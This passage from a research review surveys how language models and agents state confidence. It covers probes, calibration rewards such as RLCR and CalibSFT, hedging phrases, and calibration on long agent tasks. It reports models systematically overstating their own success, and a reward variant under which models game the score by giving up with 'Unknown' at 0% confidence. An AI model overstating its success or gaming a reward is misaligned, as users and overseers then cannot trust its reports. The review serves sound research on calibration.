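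The prompts don't fit that explanation well. The researchers told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result shows that adding a second task changes how the model represents its confidence, but it doesn't show that reasoning degrades that representation.

Evidence from a larger model suggests the opposite. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.50 before solving to 0.79 after. The gains were modest for factual recall, where there is less to work out. An agent should therefore state its confidence after it has worked through the problem.

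Miao and Ungar also used their probes to correct stated confidence. For each problem, they steered the model until its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral. But a developer who has the probe's estimate could print it directly, so the improvement mostly shows how good the probe is.

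### Answers presented as the model's own

Models also state different confidence in the same answer depending on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took multiple-choice questions and inserted each of the four options into a conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was in that option.

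| How the model gave its confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +16 points | +8 points |
| A percentage | +18 points | +11 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +27 points | +22 points |

The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The open models had 4 to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 showed the bias too. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. For the open models, the totals ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own replies. When the user seemed to have suggested the options, the totals were still 135% to 243%.

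A model could reasonably have some extra confidence in its own answers, because it normally gives the answer it rates most likely. Here the researchers chose the answers and made three quarters of them wrong, which exaggerates the harm to calibration. But the bias also appeared on school mathematics problems without listed options, where it raised the open models' ECE by an average of 0.08 to 0.14. The result is also surprising because models tend to agree with users, which should have raised their confidence in the user's answers instead.

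Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simple remedy that needs no retraining. Before asking for confidence, a developer can show the model its answer as if a user had written it. The developer would then ask the agent how likely it is that the hall opened in October 1998, rather than how sure it is of what it just wrote.

### What "I think" means

Models often report confidence in phrases such as "I think" instead of numbers. A model might use a phrase differently from people, but readers could still learn what it means if the model used it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

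One study estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict it, then averaged this figure over all the sentences that contained a given phrase. For example, if on average 80% of the new answers to trivia questions are compatible with a sentence containing "I think", then "I think" means 80% confidence on trivia questions.

These averages were fairly stable within one dataset. When the researchers used GPT-5's averages to predict its internal confidence in new sentences, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 for sentences from the same dataset and 0.26 for sentences from a different one. The organisers might therefore learn what the agent means by "I think" when it discusses opening dates, but misread the same phrase when it discusses ticket sales.

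Gemini 3.1 Pro looks steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had similar averages, so their meanings could stay stable without telling readers much. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to another, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which the researchers had counted as one of the phrases. Without them, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. These models can distinguish hedged from unhedged claims more reliably than "probably" from "possibly".

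*“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* also found that models attach substantially different probabilities to phrases such as “very likely” than people do, which is a problem for readers who rely on the ordinary meanings. It proposes learning a probability for each phrase from how often the model's claims that use it turn out to be right. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that each kind of task would need its own set of probabilities.

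### Words, numbers and abstention

An agent can express the same doubt by writing "might", by giving a low confidence score or by declining to answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested whether these three responses share a mechanism in one small open model, Qwen3 4B. They used short stories in which logic determines how certain the model should be. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. If asked whether it is in the blue box, the model should be unsure.

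The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such stories when it answered in words and in 27% when it could say "I don't know". When it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of them.

The researchers then looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that they could strengthen or weaken individually. They picked the 20 that did most to make the model write "might" or "could", and tripled their strength on the stories the model had got wrong.

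| Way of expressing doubt | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 34 | 32 |
| Abstention | 82 | 30 |
| Numbers | 241 | 1 |

Words and abstention therefore share at least part of a mechanism in this model. Numbers may depend on a different one, but the model already gave the top rating a probability of 95% on these errors, leaving the features little room to change it. The prompt for numbers was also ambiguous because the model had to rate its confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question without answering first, so a 5 could have meant that it was certain nobody could know the answer.

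Larger models can also report maximum confidence on almost every question. In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of MMLU-Pro questions, although it answered fewer than half of them correctly.

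## Can training make stated confidence match accuracy?

Models state maximum confidence so often partly because of how developers train them. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, usually with some reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, gets a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with the highest rewards. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers correctly gets the same reward whether it says it is 100% or 60% sure, so this reward doesn't encourage it to state doubt.

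For other tasks, people supply the reward by choosing the better of two answers. If they prefer answers that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that this kind of training can teach a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

### What post-training does to calibration

Pre-trained models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to their next words, but post-training made the calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace this finding to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and to OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

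*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It measured confidence by how much 50 sampled answers to each question agreed in meaning. Pre-trained models that answered without written reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

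One proposed explanation for why pre-trained models are well calibrated is that pre-training penalises miscalibration. If a model gives 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by moving some probability elsewhere, and training tends to find such easy improvements. A reward for right answers doesn't have this effect. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B fits this explanation. The pre-trained version and one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had also learned from people's or models' preferences between answers.

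Those results concern internal confidence. The effect on stated confidence depends on where researchers measure it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward based only on whether its answers were correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did the same with Qwen3 8B. The table gives the ECE of each model's stated confidence before and after this training.

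| Model and training questions | Same subject: before | Same subject: after | Other subjects: before | Other subjects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions that need several facts | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Calibration improved in the subject the model had trained on and got worse elsewhere. It improved because accuracy rose towards the model's confidence. In the first row, accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. The trained model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores as a model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer.

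Other measurements are also mixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that reinforcement learning slightly lowered one small model's expected calibration error, and attributed this to higher accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that a model's average confidence rose throughout training and that its calibration error on competition mathematics increased.

### A reward for honest confidence

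Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

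p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p − q² + 2pq − p = 2pq − q²

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

Once the agent has chosen its answer, p² is fixed. The other term is never positive and is 0 only when q equals p, so the agent does best by stating the true probability as its confidence. It then gets p² on average, and because p² grows with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

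Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being right that the hall opened in October 1998.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

With the ordinary reward, the expected value would be 0.6 in every row. The new reward also equals twice the average payoff of readers whose thresholds for acting are evenly spread, so it suits an agent that doesn't know its readers' stakes.

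The reward needs both terms. If it were only −(q − y)², an agent that had a 60% chance of being right and stated 60% confidence would score −0.24 on average. It could score 0, the best possible, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model with only this reward, and its accuracy dropped to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

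The weight on the squared error also matters. If the squared error counts double, an honest agent's expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The agent then does better by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues saw this on questions that were missing some of the necessary information, which they had removed. Accuracy on the hardest group was 10%, compared with 21% under the ordinary reward, and some responses were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one of the mathematics sets but barely changed on the other two sets. When the squared error counted only once, as in the reward Damani and colleagues use, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

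### RLCR

In Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence from 0 to 1. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. For a third of the questions, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so the model had to learn to recognize when it lacked information.

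They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
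| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. It was less successful at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by stating 62% confidence in every answer. On the other datasets, its stated confidence was still far from its accuracy, though much closer than after ordinary training.

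When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. The separate judge model matched that ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. A developer who can run two models may therefore prefer a separate judge for mathematics.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the ordinary model had to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without any analysis, using less than half as much text.

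### Confidence levels the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence level only if the model states it. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Most stated one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong.

Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, but it states 90% confidence in 98 of every 100 attempts and 40% in the other two. Training compares several attempts at the same question, and Wang and colleagues used groups of eight. There is an 85% chance that all eight attempts state 90%, and then the comparison can't show that stating 40% would have received a higher reward.

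They also derive how strongly training pushes a model towards each confidence level on average:

push = probability of stating it × (its expected reward − average expected reward)

Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time, but states 40% confidence in only 2% of its answers and 90% in the rest. With RLCR's reward, stating 40% earns an expected 0.16 and stating 90% earns −0.09, so the average is −0.085. The push towards 40% is how often the agent states it multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.02 × 0.245, or about 0.005. If the agent already stated each level half the time, the push would be about 0.06, more than ten times as strong.

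Even after training, a model's confidence can vary too little with the difficulty of the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. Despite this narrow range, training made the model's confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC across eight mathematics sets rose from 0.72 to 0.82.

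CalibSFT, the proposed remedy, adds a training stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and a program gives each response a target confidence halfway between the share of responses that were right and that response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 is 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each target level. It learns to state the target confidence for every response, but to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones.

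Adding this stage lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy. On the other subjects, RLCR's Brier score without CalibSFT was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. CalibSFT lowered the score to 0.23. Four other methods that reward confidence also became better calibrated when they started from CalibSFT.

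### Training words instead of numbers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to use phrases such as "likely" consistently. Their method needs questions but no right answers:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. For each answer, a program finds the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. A table based on how people interpret such phrases converts that share into words. For example, 55% to 70% becomes "likely", 80% to 90% becomes "very likely", and anything above 90% becomes "certain".
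4. A second model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The first model trains on the rewritten answers.

A score of 1 means the phrases matched the model's internal confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means they had no relationship to it. Before training on PopQA, a set of factual questions, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52, or 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training it scored 0.78, and it did almost as well on two other question sets it hadn't trained on. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

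This training makes the phrases more informative about what the model would say if asked again, but not necessarily about the truth. If the agent answers "1997" ten times and the hall opened in 1998, the training teaches it to write that the hall "certainly" opened in 1997. RLCR would penalise that answer, because its reward uses the correct date. Eikema and colleagues' method takes fewer resources and works without graded answers, but it can't correct an answer that is consistently wrong.

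### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Training on graded answers doesn't guarantee that a model will detect its consistent errors either. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (metacognition here means judging one's own knowledge), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy and then examined what the predictions tracked.

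They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning, so Yax and colleagues could read two quantities directly from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy is the probability the model gives the right option. Output consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ log₂(number of options)

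The two can differ completely, as these examples with four options show.

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on a wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

Yax and colleagues had models predict their accuracy on each multiple-choice question before answering it. They trained a probe on each model's activations together with a small add-on to the model, and penalised the squared difference between predicted and true accuracy. They reserved whole topics for testing. For example, models trained on medicine saw no questions about eyes, skin or physiology during training.

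The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. That comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from a percentage the model wrote and the second from the probe. Miao and Ungar's probe had already predicted accuracy well in a model they hadn't retrained, so much of this information can be present before training. The add-on also left the model unable to answer questions, so a developer would have to switch it off for the model to answer.

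#### Two signals

On the held-out medical topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On many questions, the model kept choosing the same wrong option, so its confidence was high even though its accuracy was close to zero. It never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing.

In arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out topic was easy multiplication, and the training questions included easy addition and harder multiplication. Yax and colleagues suspected that confidence followed accuracy only because the test was so similar to the training.

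Three further results support this:

- Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency when tested on medicine or academic subjects.
- Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training questions in meaning, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency than to accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).
- Early in training on medicine and academic subjects, confidence followed consistency everywhere. It later came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics.

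The models therefore seem to learn to judge how settled their own answer is, which works for any question. They also seem to learn which kinds of question they get right, but this helps only with similar questions.

The first signal might have appeared only because the probe was at the end of the network, where the model is about to produce its answer. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

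#### What this means for consistent errors

Suppose the agent answers 100 questions about concert halls and would repeat each answer if asked again. It is right on 80 of them. If its confidence follows consistency, it will be the same for all 100. Training could lower that confidence to 80%, which would make it calibrated, but the organisers still couldn't tell which 20 answers were wrong. If the agent then moved to a subject where only half of its consistent answers were right, 80% would be far too high. This may be one reason RLCR was so much better calibrated on HotpotQA than on other datasets.

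A track record can reveal some consistent errors. An agent trained on graded questions about opening dates might learn that it usually gets the dates of small halls wrong, and lower its confidence even when it would give the same year every time it was asked. Developers would need graded questions similar to the ones their users ask, and would have to test calibration again for each new subject.

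Yax and colleagues tested only small models on multiple-choice questions. A model that writes out its reasoning may detect mistakes that these models couldn't. But Althoubi found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike, which suggests that such a model would still repeat many of its remaining errors. Consistency is still useful, because capable models are usually right when they are consistent. But no result so far shows that training on one subject enables a model to detect its firmly held false beliefs in another.

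### Can a scoring rule teach the difference between chance and ignorance?

RLCR's reward depends only on the stated probability and on whether the answer was right. Suppose the agent says that the home choir will sing first, which a coin toss will decide, and that the hall opened in 1997, a year it half remembers. If each claim has a 50% chance of being right, the best confidence to state for each is 50%, which gives an expected reward of 0.5² = 0.25. The agent would get the same reward even if it wrongly attributed the first doubt to missing knowledge and the second to chance. Damani and colleagues note that their method doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

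An RLCR model could name the source of its uncertainty in the analysis it writes, but the reward doesn't depend on whether that analysis is true. Damani and colleagues found that the analyses on mathematics stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. They got more specific ones by first training the model on 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This extra training lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.10 to 0.08, but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%.

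To train an agent directly to separate chance from ignorance, a developer needs a reward that changes when the agent confuses the two, such as one based on the paired answers that Johnson and colleagues used.

If the agent can search, however, it could learn from RLCR's reward to act on the difference without reporting it. A reliable source would raise the agent's chance of giving the right opening year to 100%, and its expected reward from 0.25 to 1, but no source can improve its prediction of the toss. If each search reduces the reward by 0.1, the agent gains 0.65 by searching for the year and loses 0.1 by searching before it predicts the toss. These figures follow from the reward formula, but Damani and colleagues trained their model without tools, so their experiments don't show whether an agent would learn to search for the year and not for the toss.

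## Does confidence hold up over many-step tasks?

An agent that searches, edits files and runs code before it reports has many more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one question. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 50-step task 61% and a 100-step task 37%. Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong figure for its chance of finishing a task, even when its confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated.

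### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated whole

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent states 50% for both, which multiplies to 25%. If both steps succeed when the same toss lands heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds. The agent's confidence in each step is calibrated in both cases.

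For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. For the coin, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives 50% when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. Steps in real tasks are often positively correlated, because one mistake can spoil several of them, as with the ten start times copied from one timetable.

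Multiplication works if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. This gives 0.5 × 1 for the shared coin and 0.5 × 0 for the opposed coin. But an agent often doesn't know whether its earlier steps succeeded. Defining a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards removes the problem in theory, but nobody can check this while the agent is working. Agents can also repair some mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed task.

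Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step overestimates its chance of completing the whole task if it is overconfident in the steps, but underestimates it if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues measured both effects by having Qwen2.5 32B answer chains of four unrelated mathematics problems in one conversation, counting a chain as a success only if all four answers were right. Multiplying the stated confidences predicted 84% success on average, but only 42% of chains succeeded. Multiplying the model's real accuracy at each position gave 37%. Overconfidence in single answers therefore caused the whole overestimate, and correlation between the answers reduced it slightly.

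Correlation between steps mattered more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where each action affects the next. A step counted as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the steps' real success rates predicted that Qwen3.5 9B would get through 20 steps without a wrong one in 49% of runs, but it did so in 62%. For 50 steps, the predicted rate was 14% and the observed rate was 27%.

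### Checking confidence along the way

Instead of combining steps, a researcher can ask the agent repeatedly how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose a score for these answers, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE):

1. At each checkpoint, such as every step, the agent states the probability that the finished task will be a success.
2. When the run ends, a program pairs each of those probabilities with the outcome, 1 or 0.
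3. The program pools the pairs from all runs and checkpoints, groups them by confidence, and calculates the ECE.

TC-ECE requires only a verdict on the finished task, but pooling confidence statements across checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent is scored at its first and tenth checkpoints and says 60% at both. All 100 of its runs reach the first checkpoint, and 70 of them eventually succeed. Only 50 are still running at the tenth, and 20 of those succeed. Across both checkpoints, 90 of the 150 statements turn out right, or 60%, so TC-ECE is 0. But the agent was 10 points underconfident at the first checkpoint and 20 points overconfident at the tenth, when someone might still have intervened. A report should also give the gap between confidence and success rate at each checkpoint, with its sign, so that readers can see these errors.

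### Four models, up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues tested two models on 300 HotpotQA questions with at most six steps, and two models on ALFWorld with at most 50 steps. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model and task | TC-ECE | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
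| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were more overconfident late in a run than early, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Qwen2.5 made two errors in opposite directions, which its pooled score of 0.125 does not show. Correcting its confidence with a single formula for all steps cut that score to a nearly perfect 0.028, but the gap at the last three steps was still between 0.26 and 0.41.

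The late gap appeared even though Qwen2.5's average stated confidence fell slightly, from 49% at the first step to 45% at the sixth. The success rate was 66% across all runs, but only 13% for the few still going at the sixth step. Runs that take much longer than normal usually fail, and the agent didn't allow enough for this.

The researchers used that fact to fit a very simple program that predicts success from the step number alone. On ALFWorld, it predicted success much better than the models' own stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 on Qwen3.5's runs and 0.77 against 0.29 on Llama's. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and Llama's fell below that because it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

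The step number was much less useful on HotpotQA. For Qwen2.5, it had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.59 for stated confidence, a difference too small to show which is better. Gemini's runs were all short, so the step number was no better than guessing, and Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better. Developers therefore need to compare the two on their own tasks before relying on an agent's forecasts.

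An agent can also be underconfident about single steps while being overconfident about the whole task. At late steps on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 was 31 points underconfident about its next action and 42 points overconfident about the task, so lowering all its confidence figures would worsen its underconfidence about the next action.

Overconfidence in a single wrong step can make an agent fail the whole task. On ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through Qwen3.5's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and both models were about 85% confident in the action at that step. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the error. But at most one in ten of these runs succeeded, because the agent had used up steps making the error and recovering from it. The evidence on long tasks comes only from these two small models.

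### Predicting success on programming tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested larger models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent has to change several files in a real software project. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read files but couldn't run the tests. When it gave an estimate before the attempt, it saw only the task and the project. When it gave one afterwards, it also saw the finished code. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

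| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every prediction was far too high on average. There is also no sign that seeing the finished code helped the models tell successes from failures. AUROC was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterwards, though with so few successes these differences could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand, warning that it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised this to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, which failed.

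Estimates made during the run fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its real success rate. The drop was a poor warning of failure, since Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. It is consistent with the late overconfidence on ALFWorld because Kaddour and colleagues took readings at fixed fractions of every run. Quick successes therefore still counted in their late averages, whereas on ALFWorld those runs had ended before the late steps.

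Telling the reviewer to look for bugs brought its predictions closer to the truth. If it did this by finding real faults, its confidence should have fallen mainly on bad code. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on code that passed and 12 on code that failed, so the instruction only made it more pessimistic overall. A standard correction fitted to the outcomes cut GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs cut it only to 0.30.

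Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on code that passed and 16 on code that failed, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failing code suggest some real detection of bugs, although neither difference was statistically clear. In one case, an ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line change that added a field to a list, but the change failed. The bug-hunting reviewer was only 25% confident, having noticed that a later function would still leave the field out.

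### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

A reviewer who has to name the possible faults may do better still by giving each one its own probability. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, turn this into a method that needs only the text of one finished run:

1. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims, all of which must hold. It also rewrites general claims to fit the task. "The bug is fixed" might become "the loop processes every item exactly once".
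2. The model searches the agent's record for evidence about each of the smallest claims. It cites the steps and marks the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
3. In a separate call for each of these claims, a model reads the evidence and a shortened record, and gives a probability.
4. A program multiplies the probabilities.

The "unverified" mark covers a common kind of failure, in which an agent does something sensible but never confirms that it worked. The instructions tell the model not to treat such a claim as false, but to judge how likely it is to be true anyway. For the concert website, the result might look like this:

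| Claim | Evidence | Mark | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking page takes payments | A test payment went through at step 14 | Supported | 95% |
| Buyers receive a confirmation email | The agent gave up trying to read the mail log at step 25 | Unverified | 70% |
| The page shows this year's prices | A price from last year appears at step 31 | Undermined | 20% |

The product is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 13%. The organisers can see that the prices are the main problem, as they could with the records for individual claims described earlier. But the method uses only what the agent did and runs no checks of its own.

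The graph can also miss evidence. In one office task, an agent entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it and finished the job. The graph included the rejection but not the correction, so the estimated confidence was 10% for the claim that the agent had followed the rules and 8% for the whole task. A user who opened the cited step could find the correction and overrule the estimate.

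#### Results on three benchmarks

King and colleagues used 2,094 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified (programming), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office work with many tools) and SkillsBench (long tasks that come with instructions). The table shows results with Qwen3.8 27B judging the runs. "Token probabilities" refers to how much probability Qwen assigned to the wording of the agent's last action.

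| Method | SWE-Bench: ECE | SWE-Bench: AUROC | Enterprise: ECE | Enterprise: AUROC | SkillsBench: ECE | SkillsBench: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The graphs had much lower calibration error (ECE) than direct statements, but they were no better at separating successes from failures (AUROC) on two of the benchmarks, and worse on SWE-Bench. Runs from two commercial coding agents showed a similar pattern. On OpenAI's Codex, ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.05 while AUROC barely changed. On Anthropic's Claude Code, ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for direct statements.

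The graphs had Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks. Always stating the average success rate, which was 73%, 39% and 49%, would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The graphs don't need those rates, so they are useful when an agent is new and nobody has graded its work. But a developer with a few hundred graded runs could get nearly the same score by stating the average every time. Direct statements scored worse than either method, at 0.22, 0.47 and 0.41.

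#### Does multiplying just lower the numbers?

Directly stated confidence is too high, and multiplying probabilities can only lower it. If every claim gets 95%, the product is 77% for five claims and 46% for fifteen. The method might therefore look well calibrated simply because it multiplies enough numbers.

An experiment on a separate set of development tasks supports this suspicion. When a model saw the finished graph but gave a single probability for the whole task, ECE was 0.35. Scoring each claim separately and multiplying the scores cut ECE to 0.10. AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.68, but it reached 0.73 when the model had no graph and only followed advice to think in terms of claims and evidence. The graph alone therefore does little for calibration, and the full method doesn't give the best ranking.

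King and colleagues also combined the same claim probabilities in different ways, which isolates the effect of multiplication.

| Rule | Enterprise: ECE | Enterprise: AUROC | SWE-Smith: ECE | SWE-Smith: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Lowest probability | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

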